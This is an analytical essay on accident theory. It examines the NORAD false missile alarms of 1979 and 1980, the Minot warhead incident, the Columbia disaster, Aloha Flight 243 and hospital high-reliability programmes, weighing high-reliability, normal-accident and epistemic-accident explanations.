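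When something looked odd, the command posts conferred by telephone. Duty officers handled the lowest level of conference. A threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Holding about seven a day gave the officers a great deal of practice. Only four alarms during this period led to a threat assessment conference.

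### The training scenario of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a large Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. According to a report by the defence secretary, Harold Brown, a simulated attack had got into the live warning display, and the computers had automatically sent it on to the other command posts. Odom (1979) passed Brown's report to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in *NORAD False Alarm*.

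The staff at NORAD couldn't tell at first glance that the attack was false. But within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that the warning conflicted with the sensor data. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had found none of the reported submarine missiles. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after it began.

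By then some forces had reacted. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. It also reprints a story that Brzezinski told Robert Gates, later head of the CIA. An aide woke Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call told him other warning systems had seen nothing. The date of this story is uncertain, because the June 1980 alarm also came at about three in the morning. Brzezinski believed the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation, so even a six-minute correction could have used up nearly all of that time.

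According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing software on its warning computers when a simulated attack moved into the live display, in a way that nobody could later reproduce. Newspapers reported instead that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's staff had foreseen this kind of trouble and asked for a separate computer for testing, but couldn't get the money. After the false alarm they got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors. In the meantime, Brown told Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning everyone concerned had "eliminated" the possibility of a repeat.

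### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

The first sign came on 28 May, when for six seconds SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles and a display in Maryland showed 9,000. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records that nobody raised the alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

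At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later the number rose sharply. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's controller nevertheless ordered the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, within two minutes of the first warning. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed.

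Hart and Goldwater list three things that revealed the error: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people had recognized the mistake within two or three minutes.

It took them much longer to end the alert. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way to close the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level also set off measures to protect the forces, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had already confirmed that there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

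On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time, according to the log in Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), the Pentagon's conference closed four minutes after the first false display. SAC took seventeen minutes to stand down.

Brown defended SAC's quick reaction. Armed bombers no longer patrolled in the air, so their crews had to respond to any warning, however unlikely it looked. Ending the patrols had removed the kind of danger that led to the Thule crash, but it left the bombers more dependent on the warning system and more exposed to its mistakes.

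The chip may not fully explain the errors. A fault that wrote only 2s would not produce the count of 9,000 missiles on 28 May, or the count of six that appeared at the Pentagon on 6 June. In July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

### Why the first repairs did not prevent the second failure

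After November, NORAD worked to keep test data out of the live system. This was sensible, but it addressed only one way for a false attack to reach SAC's screen. The chip was elsewhere in the system, downstream of the computers that analysed the sensor data. NORAD's own screens were fed by another route and stayed normal throughout, and nobody there could see what the equipment was sending to everyone else.

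The repairs after June were broader. NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages and a program to check that they matched the data going in. It also changed the line-check message so it no longer looked like an attack warning. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

This last change would also have helped in November, because it works whether the false attack on the screen comes from a training scenario, a chip or something nobody has thought of. It did not require new sensors, because SAC already had the direct data in 1979. An engineer who had started from the outcome to be avoided, bombers reacting to an attack that no sensor had detected, might have proposed it seven months earlier.

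On 28 May, NORAD could also have switched to its backup computer, which had completely different hardware and software. It did so only after the alarm on 6 June. Switching nine days earlier would probably have prevented both June alarms, but officers would have lost some displays that helped them to assess an attack in detail. The case for switching is clearer in hindsight, because random faults sent out false data two or three times a year and the one on 28 May had lasted six seconds.

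The decision to search for the fault on live equipment is harder to excuse. According to a 4 June fact sheet for the president, published by the National Security Archive, all testing and corrective work was moving to a separate computer. Two days later, engineers ran the working system in the configuration that had failed and set off another alert. They had installed a program to catch the error, but it did not work. The separate test centre did not begin operating until September.

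NORAD learned something between the two failures. No fighters took off in June 1980, and the second alarm that month did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference, as the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records. But GAO later testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that false events had continued despite the repairs.

GAO considered the November and June failures preventable, but it was less hopeful about sensors misreading real objects, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions." Neither failure is good evidence that foresight is impossible, since the staff had foreseen the first, and anyone who asked what a single wrong digit would do to the line-check message could have foreseen the second. They are better evidence that an organization may not pay for foresight until something has gone wrong.

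### Six warheads that nobody missed

In August 2007, a B-52 flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana carrying cruise missiles that should have been unarmed, but six of them had nuclear warheads. By the usual figure, nobody missed the warheads for about 36 hours. Several groups were supposed to check the missiles between the storage bunker and take-off, so every check must have failed or never happened. Sagan used the incident as an example of social shirking.

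NORAD and Minot both had several layers of checks, but NORAD found its error in minutes, while the error at Minot went unnoticed for more than a day. A false attack appears on a screen and officers have to explain it, whereas a misplaced warhead looks much like a dummy. NORAD's officers also had a second, independent source of information, while at Minot anyone who relied on the previous check added nothing to it.

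No one had planned to move the warheads, so for those 36 hours they lacked the protection nuclear weapons normally receive. They came to no harm because nobody tried to steal them and the aircraft didn't crash, and the people responsible for them contributed very little to that outcome.

### Success or warning?

Hart and Goldwater interpreted the events of June 1980 favourably. The electronics had produced false information, they wrote, but people had evaluated it correctly, so "in a real sense the total system worked properly." Brown had drawn the same lesson from the November error, telling Carter that the system corrects errors before they cascade. High-reliability theorists could add that the officers did much of what the theory recommends. They noticed an anomaly without knowing its cause, checked it against independent data, and took steps that were easy to undo.

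Sagan found this interpretation far too reassuring. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the alarms might have ended worse if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of them, or if relations with Moscow had been tenser. He also argued that officials had persuaded themselves the system was foolproof, and that they blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes to avoid admitting it was badly designed.

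The documents support part of this. Brown wrote in June 1980 that he was confident human safeguards would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off in November because of an earlier alert, but Sagan found that there had been no such alert. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained at the time about false alerts, describing a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me."

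In private, though, officials were not always complacent. Brown told Carter that the June failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was very serious. Brzezinski reported in *Missile Warning Incident* (1980) that a panel of experts would review the whole system, not just the case at hand. Sagan was right that the response to the November error had been too narrow, but the response to the June failures was considerably better.

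The theorists argued over Sagan's book in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* in 1994. La Porte titled his comment "A Strawman Speaks Up". He and Rochlin objected that the Berkeley group had set out to describe how certain organizations manage to be so reliable, and had never claimed that those organizations would avoid every accident. They argued that the two theories answer different questions and are not true rivals, so Sagan's test unfairly held their work to predictions they had not made.

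Perrow welcomed the book in a comment titled "The Enhancement of a Theory of Accidents". He thought Sagan had improved on normal accident theory by showing how group interests work against safety. In his reply, "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability", Sagan went further and argued that researchers should ask who gains and who loses from safety measures. The sociologist Lee Clarke had already sided with Sagan in a 1993 review, "Drs. Pangloss and Strangelove Meet Organizational Theory", named after Voltaire's optimist and the mad adviser in Stanley Kubrick's film about nuclear war.

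La Porte and Rochlin fairly complained that studying how carriers operate in peacetime didn't commit them to a prediction about nuclear bombers in a crisis. But this defence makes their theory less useful. If high-reliability theory only describes organizations that have done well so far, a government can't use it to judge whether a dangerous technology will be safe when well managed. Soule (2020) points out that the disagreement matters because it bears on whether society should accept such technologies at all. Perrow similarly protected his theory by reserving the term "normal accident" for organizations that had tried very hard to be safe.

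The dispute continued after 1994. When Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the theories in 2009, Perrow answered that complexity and coupling don't depend on how long a system has been running. He also suggested that the misuse of bureaucratic power could explain some accidents, which is close to Sagan's position. *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that critics thought Perrow focused too narrowly on technology to explain the social side of accidents. NORAD's failures fit that criticism well. The system was complex, with 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, but the most damaging decision in 1979 was to keep running tests on the live equipment because a separate computer cost too much.

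### Telling skill from luck

A contained failure is better evidence of skill if people used a check designed for the purpose, the check would also have worked in worse conditions, and the error did not happen again.

| Event | Did a designed check contain it? | Would the check have worked in worse conditions? | Did the error recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Yes, comparison with the sensors | Probably in peacetime, less surely in a crisis | Not this one, but a different fault produced false attacks in 1980 |
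| June 1980 | Yes, the same comparison | Probably in peacetime, though inconsistent numbers made the error easier to spot | Yes, three times in ten days |
| Minot, 2007 | No, the checks before take-off all failed | A theft or crash could have come before anyone noticed | Not known, but in 2006 nose-cone assemblies for nuclear missiles went to Taiwan by mistake |

NORAD does well on the first test. The military had built two kinds of sensor so that each could check the other, and comparing them exposed two unrelated faults. This is the best support in the nuclear record for the claim that failures can be detected without a complete list of their possible causes.

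Officers sometimes had to depart from the rules, however. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom 1979) describes an alarm on 3 October 1979, when a radar indicated with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the procedure, the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have called a conference that included Brzezinski and Brown. The officers considered doing so but held a lower-level conference instead. The object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. The officers' judgment, rather than the written procedure, kept the alarm at a lower level, and it was reasonable because an attacker would have little reason to aim at open sea.

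Sagan's argument is strongest on the second test, though a rough calculation shows its limits. The 147 possibly threatening detections came over about 788,000 minutes. If each detection occupied the officers for ten minutes, and a false alarm from the computers also lasted ten, the two would overlap whenever one began within ten minutes of the other. The chance of this for any given false alarm is 147 × 20 / 788,000, or about one in 270, so in peacetime NORAD did not need much luck to avoid the coincidence.

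The figure assumes that the two kinds of event are independent, but in a crisis they would not be. Both sides would be moving forces and launching aircraft, and a missile test could look like an attack. NORAD's equipment would be under more strain, as the Moorestown radar was in 1962. Officers would also be more willing to believe a warning. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, attributes some of the scepticism in November 1979 to low tension between the two countries.

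No Soviet attack ever came, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking would have had a perfect record, and outcomes alone can't distinguish that officer from one who checked the sensors carefully. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the controllers would have coped with a real attack that began amid erroneous data, and Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. To measure the officers' skill, an organization would have to run drills that mix simulated attacks with simulated faults, and count both the attacks dismissed as faults and the faults mistaken for attacks.

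### What a record without disasters can prove

A close call shows that a dangerous error can happen, which raises the estimated risk of disaster, but also that people contained it on one occasion, which lowers the estimate. Suppose that in 1978 an outsider expected an alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference once every ten years, with a one in 100 chance that people would fail to contain it, or one disaster in 1,000 years. The outsider then learns of four such alarms in eighteen months, all contained. The four successes are weak evidence about containment, since they would not be surprising even if containment failed a third of the time. But the alarms were about 27 times as frequent as expected, so the estimated risk rises to one disaster in fewer than 40 years.

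The one-in-100 figure is invented and may well be much too high, because senior leaders had many more decisions to make between starting a bomber's engines and using its weapons. But the estimate rises by nearly the same proportion whatever figure the outsider starts with. Each contained alarm can be a success for the people on duty and still be a reason to think the system is more dangerous than it seemed.

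The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion in some 80 years proves less than people tend to assume. By the rule of three, it is compatible with a rate of up to 3/80, or nearly 4% a year. If the true rate were 1% a year, the chance of 80 years without an accident would be 0.99^80, or about 45%. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be about 92%. The record therefore favours the lower rate by only about two to one, although over the next fifty years a 1% rate implies a 39% chance of an accident and a 0.1% rate about 5%.

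These calculations treat every year alike, which overstates how much evidence the record provides. The end of airborne alert and the changes to warheads may have lowered the rate, but if so, the early years are weaker evidence of today's rate. If only the last forty years resemble the present, the upper bound doubles to 7.5%.

Small failures are a better source of evidence because there are more of them. Someone could estimate how well each safeguard worked, without waiting for a disaster, if they knew how often false data left NORAD, how far each error travelled and which check stopped it. According to Hart and Goldwater, nobody had kept a record of those errors before June 1980.

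## The Columbia shuttle and Aloha Flight 243, whose warning signs were missed

NASA, the American space agency, had the kind of record that NORAD lacked, because its staff had documented foam breaking off the space shuttle's fuel tank for more than twenty years. But its managers came to treat this history as evidence that the foam was harmless. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up over Texas, 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, and all seven astronauts died. Fifteen years earlier, an Aloha Airlines jet had lost much of its cabin roof over Hawaii because of metal fatigue that engineers believed they could manage. Signs of trouble preceded both accidents. People at NASA noticed the signs and explained them away, whereas the people responsible for the Aloha jet had much less reason to see danger in them, given accepted engineering knowledge.

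### The foam strike

Shuttle crews flew in the orbiter, a winged craft that rode into space attached to a tank of very cold liquid oxygen and hydrogen. Foam insulation kept ice from forming on the tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that a large piece of foam came off 81.7 seconds after launch from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand near one of the points where the orbiter was attached. A fifth of a second later, it hit the front edge of the left wing. According to NASA (2011), the piece was 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide, and was moving at more than 400 miles an hour relative to the orbiter. The impact broke a panel of reinforced carbon-carbon, the material that shielded the wing's edge from the heat of re-entry. When *Columbia* returned sixteen days later, air that was probably hotter than 5,000 degrees Fahrenheit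 entered the wing and melted its aluminium structure.

The shuttle's designers had foreseen that debris could damage the orbiter. They required that the tank shed no debris from the critical area, and because they expected only tiny pieces to hit the orbiter, they required its heat shield to withstand only impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds. During Columbia's flight, engineers estimated that the foam that struck the wing had a volume of about 1,200 cubic inches and a speed of about 750 feet per second. At a density of 2.4 pounds per cubic foot, it would weigh 1.67 pounds and have a kinetic energy of ½ × (1.67/32.2) × 750², or about 14,600 foot-pounds (dividing by 32.2 converts weight to mass). The foam struck at a shallow angle, and at 20 degrees only about 12% of this energy would come from motion into the wing, which is still more than 280,000 times the limit in the requirement.

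### How foam loss became normal

On *Columbia*'s first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. Engineers said that if they had known what the tank would shed, they would have had difficulty clearing the shuttle to fly. Tanks shed foam on later flights too, and the board found photographic evidence of it on 65 of the 79 missions with available pictures. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left ramp.

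| Flight | Foam missing from the left ramp | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| *Challenger*, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Repaired the tiles and closed the matter |
| *Columbia*, January 1990 | Part of a patch up to 28 inches across | Made small vent holes in nearby foam |
| *Columbia*, June 1992 | About 26 by 10 inches | One office accepted the risk, another saw no safety issue |
| *Columbia*, October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | None, because nobody noticed until 2003 |
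| *Columbia*, March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | None, for the same reason |
| *Atlantis*, October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Ordered a study and kept flying |

Only 72 of the 113 shuttle missions had pictures good enough to show whether the left ramp had lost foam. It had lost foam on seven of those 72, or about one in ten, including *Columbia*'s last flight. NASA also could not look for weak spots before launch, because it had no qualified way to examine installed foam without damaging it, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*.

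After the foam loss in October 2002, NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying it as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required engineers to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers asked for a study instead, and let its deadline slip until after *Columbia*'s planned return. At the review for the next flight, the manager of the tank project argued that lost foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. But by the project's count, only three of those flights had lost foam from a ramp. Three harmless losses are compatible, at the 95% level, with up to a 63% chance that any one loss will do serious damage, because (1 − 0.63)³ is about 0.05. The board later found that six such losses had occurred before *Columbia*'s last flight, which lowers this bound only to 39%.

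NASA's headquarters safety office told the same review that there was a 99% chance that the ramp would not shed foam. Its calculation left out three known losses, included the right ramp, which had never been seen to shed any, and assumed that no foam had come off when there were no pictures. At a rate of one loss in ten flights, there was a 19% chance of at least one loss in the next two flights, the second of which was *Columbia*'s.

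The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this pattern the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as routine because nothing bad has followed it yet. She developed the idea from the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of the booster rockets. The seals had eroded on earlier flights, although the design did not allow any erosion. In a chapter of *NASA Cultures*, Vaughan describes how engineers examined the first damage, calculated that the seal could tolerate more, and then used that decision as a precedent. Sometimes a flight with damage was followed by one without, so they thought they had solved the problem. Some damage occurred in such unusual conditions that a repeat seemed unlikely. Eventually damage became so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted.

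People can normalize a danger in this way without breaking any rules. Vaughan found that NASA's staff were convinced they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed the procedures. Almost every flight produced anomalies, and a tight budget and schedule left little time or money to study the ambiguous ones. Senior officials relied on the project engineers for analysis, so once the engineers had judged a problem acceptable, that was the judgment the officials received. Vaughan calls this last effect structural secrecy, because the organization's structure hides the danger without anyone intending to conceal it.

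Foam was less likely to cause alarm than the O-rings, whose growing erosion had prompted a series of memos expressing concern. Even before the first launch, NASA had expected to replace damaged tiles and had budgeted for it as maintenance, so engineers who found dents after a flight saw what they expected. Someone trained to notice departures from routine, as sailors on a carrier are, would have had little to react to.

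The board adopted Vaughan's idea, but this isn't independent support for it, because Vaughan had joined the board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006). Her 1996 book on *Challenger* provides stronger support, since it ended by predicting another accident on the grounds that the same pressures remained. The commission that investigated *Challenger* had recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA, but the agency set up an office without that authority, and later cuts reduced the safety staff again.

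### The requests for pictures

NASA's photo analysts spotted the strike on Friday 17 January, the day after launch. None of their cameras gave a clear view. One had lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. Bob Page, who led the analysts, asked a manager, Wayne Hale, to obtain pictures of the wing in orbit, which would require the military's help. A contractor initially classified the strike as "out-of-family", meaning outside previous experience. But by Friday afternoon, before anyone had analysed the strike, senior managers had indicated that they saw no safety issue.

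Engineers at Boeing worked through the holiday weekend anyway. They used Crater, a mathematical model that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles, and it predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this, partly because Crater had overestimated damage in tests, but those tests had used pieces of up to three cubic inches, and the foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times as large. For the wing's edge they had a similar model based on tests with ice, which implied that an impact at more than 15 degrees would go through. In one of their scenarios the foam hit the edge at 21 degrees, but they reasoned that foam is less dense than ice and would probably not get through. The engineers therefore also played a part in dismissing the danger, and the board found that nobody fully explained their assumptions to the managers.

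On Monday someone noted in a log that the piece seemed similar in size to the one *Atlantis* had lost in October. The board saw this as a first attempt to treat the strike as almost "in-family", NASA's term for a problem it had already encountered, analysed and understood. But this piece had hit the wing, whereas the October piece had hit a booster rocket.

Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, emailed on Sunday to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, but got no answer. On Tuesday he asked for outside help getting pictures. A separate enquiry that began with the contractor's engineers reached the Defense Department, which started to act on it. Managers turned the engineers down. According to *NASA Cultures*, the managers objected that the engineers had not used the proper channels, and expected them to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA normally required proof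 that it was safe. By contrast, even the most junior sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop flying on a suspicion.

The board counted three requests for pictures and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. One opportunity required no help from the military. Astronaut David Brown had filmed the tank as it fell away and sent 35 seconds of video to the ground, but the ramp had turned out of view. The board concluded that he had more footage, but nobody asked him for it.

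Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, looked again at NASA's argument for flying after the October foam loss. "Rationale was lousy then and still is," she wrote on Tuesday. The board thought her attention had already moved to the next launch, which a flawed argument might delay. She saw that the reasoning was weak but did not consider what that meant for the crew in orbit.

### Whether the crew could have been saved

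Ham had told her team that morning that the strike hardly mattered while *Columbia* was in orbit, since "there is not much we can do about it." If she was right, pictures would not have helped the crew. At the board's request, NASA studied what it could have done if it had confirmed the damage early.

The board considered a rescue challenging but feasible. By resting and saving supplies, the crew could have lasted until about 15 February, when they would have run out of the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the air. Workers were already preparing *Atlantis* for a launch on 1 March, and by working around the clock they might have had it ready by 10 February, leaving a margin of only five days. *Atlantis* would also have carried its own crew into orbit with the foam problem unsolved and about a one-in-ten chance of losing foam from the left ramp. Alternatively, the astronauts could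 have packed the hole with scraps of metal and bags of water, which would freeze. Engineers could not show that this repair would have survived re-entry.

Prompt detection would therefore have given the crew a chance, though rescue was far from certain. But Ham believed nothing could be done, so she had little reason to look for damage, and without confirmed damage nobody had a reason to work out a rescue. Weick thought that people notice more when they have more ways to respond, and this case fits his view well. Organizations can avoid this problem by planning responses before they know what damage they will face. The board recommended that, before flying the shuttle again, NASA develop ways to inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit.

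An earlier flight shows that looking for damage isn't enough. In December 1988, debris from a booster rocket hit *Atlantis*, and at Mission Control's request the crew filmed the orbiter with a camera on its robotic arm. The commander, Robert Gibson, said later that it looked as if someone had blasted it with a shotgun. Engineers were still surprised by how bad the damage was when *Atlantis* landed. A whole tile was missing, and luck seems to have saved the crew, because the tile had covered a thick aluminium plate that may have kept the hot air from burning through.

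### What the board took from each theory

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on both high-reliability theory and normal accident theory. It wrote that NASA's managers had failed to detect weak signals, which is a high-reliability diagnosis, and that "complex systems almost always fail in complex ways", which is closer to Perrow. The board decided that neither theory fully explained the accident, but it judged NASA's organization by ideas from both, including open communication, avoiding oversimplification, and the ability to work in both centralized and decentralized ways.

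High-reliability theory fits the events better than Perrow's theory of normal accidents. The team managing the flight was meant to gather information quickly from many places, but Vaughan found that it deferred to rank and reduced the engineers' influence. Perrow's theory fits poorly because the accident followed a simple sequence that the original requirements had tried to prevent, in which foam damaged the wing and hot air entered through the hole. Perrow did not consider *Challenger* a normal accident either. However, the board already knew that NASA had failed when it judged the organization. It could show that NASA lacked the habits high-reliability theory recommends, but not that those habits would have saved *Columbia*.

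The board found that NASA had procedures for analysing hazards when it designed or changed a part, but none for updating the analysis when something unexpected happened. Six losses of foam from the same ramp could have prompted engineers to reconsider what a large piece might do to a wing. Instead, NASA either closed the file on each loss it noticed or left a study of it unfinished.

### The roof of Flight 243

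On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243 was at 24,000 feet on its way from Hilo to Honolulu when about 18 feet of the cabin's roof and upper walls tore away. *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, a summary by the National Transportation Safety Board, reports that 95 people were on board. The rush of air swept flight attendant Clarabelle Lansing out of the aircraft to her death, and eight other people were seriously injured. The pilots could still steer and landed on Maui.

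Engineers knew that a Boeing 737's metal skin would crack with age, because the cabin is pressurized and depressurized on every flight. As Downer (2010) explains in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, they had designed the skin to fail safely. Strips called tear straps divided it into ten-inch squares. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn, so that one small panel would flap open and let the pressure out. The design allowed for a crack up to 40 inches long, and engineers believed that no crack could grow from undetectable to that length between inspections.

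Boeing had tested this design by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurized section, and the skin flapped open as intended. It also pressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the aircraft's design life of 75,000 flights, and found no major cracks. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 737-297 N73711, Thursday 28 April 1988* records that the Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights, averaging 24 minutes each. That exceeded its design life but was only about 60% of the number Boeing had simulated.

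The test fuselage, however, was new, dry and properly glued. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and flew in warm, salty air, and the glue between its sheets of metal had not bonded well. Salt water seeped in and corroded the metal, which put more stress on the rivets, and tiny cracks formed around many rivet holes at once. Engineers knew about this kind of damage but did not consider it especially dangerous. They had not realized that cracks in a row could suddenly join into one too long for the tear straps to stop.

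Suppose the rivets are an inch apart. A single crack must grow about 20 inches at each end to become 40 inches long. If every hole in the row has a crack on both sides, each crack meets the next after growing less than half an inch, so at the same rate of growth the row fails in about a fortieth of the time. An inspection schedule with a wide safety margin for a single crack may therefore have no margin when the whole row is cracked.

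In a letter after the accident, the NTSB wrote that numerous small cracks had probably joined to form a large one, similar to a crack that a passenger saw when boarding. The passenger did not mention it to the crew. A mechanic who saw it would presumably have grounded the aircraft, because a visible crack was the kind of warning the design relied on. The passenger did not have a mechanic's training, and may well have assumed that the airline already knew.

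### Downer's epistemic accidents

The sociologist John Downer uses Flight 243 to illustrate what he calls an epistemic accident, one caused by a technical belief that was false even though there were good reasons to hold it. His general argument is that engineers can't reproduce the whole world in a laboratory, so they have to judge which conditions matter enough to include. Boeing's engineers, for instance, counted how often they pressurized the fuselage but did not also expose it to nineteen years of sea air. Engineers must base these judgments on theories supported by earlier tests, which also left things out. Some well-supported beliefs will therefore be wrong, and no procedure can reliably identify them before something fails.

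Downer compares these accidents with Perrow's. Both kinds are unavoidable, but for different reasons.

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Small faults combine in a way nobody expected | Engineers rely on a reasonable belief that is false |
| Most likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Likely to happen again in the same way? | No, because the combination is so rare | Yes, until engineers correct the belief |
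| What engineers learn | Little about the parts involved | That an accepted theory needs changing |

If Downer is right, better organization cannot eliminate epistemic accidents. High-reliability theorists assume that trouble shows up as a departure from normal, but a false belief can also distort people's idea of what normal is. Before the Aloha accident, someone could have looked at small cracks around the rivets of a 737 and correctly reported, by the standards of the time, that they were no cause for alarm. In *Corporate Cultures as Precursors to Accidents*, the sociologist Ron Westrum reached a similar view. He thought that organizations with an excellent flow of information rarely have accidents caused by neglecting a known problem, but still suffer from design flaws that nobody has seen.

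Downer's argument establishes that epistemic accidents can happen, but not how often. He grants that they may be a small minority, that many accidents result from organizational failings, and that it is still worth studying how to organize better. He also expects people to use the idea to escape blame, and he offers no simple rule for telling an epistemic accident from a negligent one.

Flight 243 is a disputed example. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, reports on its page *Boeing 737-200* that the NTSB officially attributed the accident to the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect significant disbonding and fatigue damage. Investigators found damage on other aircraft in Aloha's fleet, and the industry already knew that the glue on early 737s was unreliable. Aloha replied that it had followed all the regulator's instructions. Downer notes that American accident reports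 customarily assign blame, and that this one led to few if any penalties. Both explanations are probably partly right. Better inspections might have caught the damage, but the inspectors' schedule was based on a mistaken idea of how much time they had.

Downer warns against explaining accidents by pointing to doubts that people ignored. Engineers always have unresolved doubts, he argues, and an airline that waited to settle them all would never fly. That is fair, but it doesn't excuse NASA. Boeing had tested its main beliefs about the 737's skin, though under conditions that proved too favourable, whereas nobody at NASA had tested what a large piece of foam would do to the wing's edge. When the board fired a piece of foam at a wing panel after the accident, it made a hole about 16 inches across. NASA could have run that test years earlier, and during the flight its engineers had asked for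 a picture that might have shown whether the wing was damaged.

### Containing failures that nobody predicted

An accident that nobody could have foreseen can still be contained. The pilots of Flight 243 did not know why the roof had gone, and the wind was too loud for them to speak to air traffic control. They set the emergency transponder and landed as quickly as they dared at the nearest suitable airport, which is a sensible response to many kinds of damage. Seat belts, which are useful in many kinds of accident, held the passengers in place. But those on board were also very lucky. According to Downer, no other large airliner has survived such severe structural damage, and a slightly larger tear might have destroyed the aircraft.

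Airlines and manufacturers can also learn from an epistemic accident, because the mistaken belief behind it will cause more accidents until someone corrects it. After Flight 243, engineers changed their views on fatigue, tear straps and the safe life of a fuselage. They began to plan maintenance more around how cracks grow, and less around a fixed number of safe flights. Downer wrote in 2010 that there had been no similar accident since. He attributes much of the safety of modern airliners to this kind of learning, and to manufacturers' reluctance to replace materials they know well. They were slow to switch from aluminium to newer composites, for example, because they would have had to give up decades of knowledge about how aluminium fails.

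This knowledge came from hundreds of accidents, which killed thousands of people. It also depends on investigators being able to find out what happened. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, broke up and fell into the sea. The airline stopped its Comet flights but resumed them in March, before investigators had found the cause, and in April a second Comet broke up in the same way. The authorities then grounded the aircraft, and investigators eventually found that fatigue cracks had started at the corners of the square windows. Flight 243's pilots managed to land, so investigators could examine the damaged aircraft. Downer believes that if it had disappeared into the ocean, others would have failed in the same way.

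## Hospitals that adopted high-reliability practices

Harm in hospitals is harder to notice than an aircraft accident because it happens to one patient at a time, through a wrong dose, a fall or an infected catheter, and often nobody records it. After the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, drew attention to such errors in 1999, many hospitals turned to high-reliability theory. These hospitals offer the best chance to test whether the theory's practices make an organization more reliable, because they have records from before they adopted them. The Berkeley group, by contrast, studied organizations that were already reliable.

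### What the hospitals introduced

In 2019 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) asked its Evidence Synthesis Program to review hospitals' high-reliability programmes. The review found that most programmes included similar activities. Hospitals trained staff to prevent errors, appointed safety coaches to help colleagues use the training, held short daily meetings called huddles, and publicized "good catches", errors that someone had stopped in time. In *Serious Safety Events*, Cincinnati Children's describes a daily briefing where key staff discuss possible problems and how to remove them. *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022) describes a pilot at the Truman VA hospital in Missouri, where leaders also walked round the hospital every day and clinical teams trained in simulations once a year.

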